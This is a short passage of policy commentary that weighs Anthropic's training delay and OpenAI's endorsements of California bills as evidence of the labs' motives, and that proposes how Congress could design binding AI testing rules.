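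The labs' sacrifices are better evidence of their impartiality than their writing. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay was costly, though it may also have reassured investors. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had not supported before. Governor Newsom signed two of them the day OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsement came too late to help those two through the legislature.

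The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block them, whereas OpenAI's November essay relies on standards that labs agree on among themselves and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI. Under OpenAI's version, the labs could still weaken the limits together or refuse to join.

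A lab risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, and by early December Congress had not passed one. The new Congress could learn more about a lab's motives by keeping the duties in Amodei's plan and removing the parts that mainly benefit the labs. It could, for example, leave state laws in force and have public staff design the tests. If a lab still supported the bill, that would be good evidence that it wanted the rules for the public's sake. If it withdrew its support, the bill would still be worth passing, since a binding law does not need the lab's consent.
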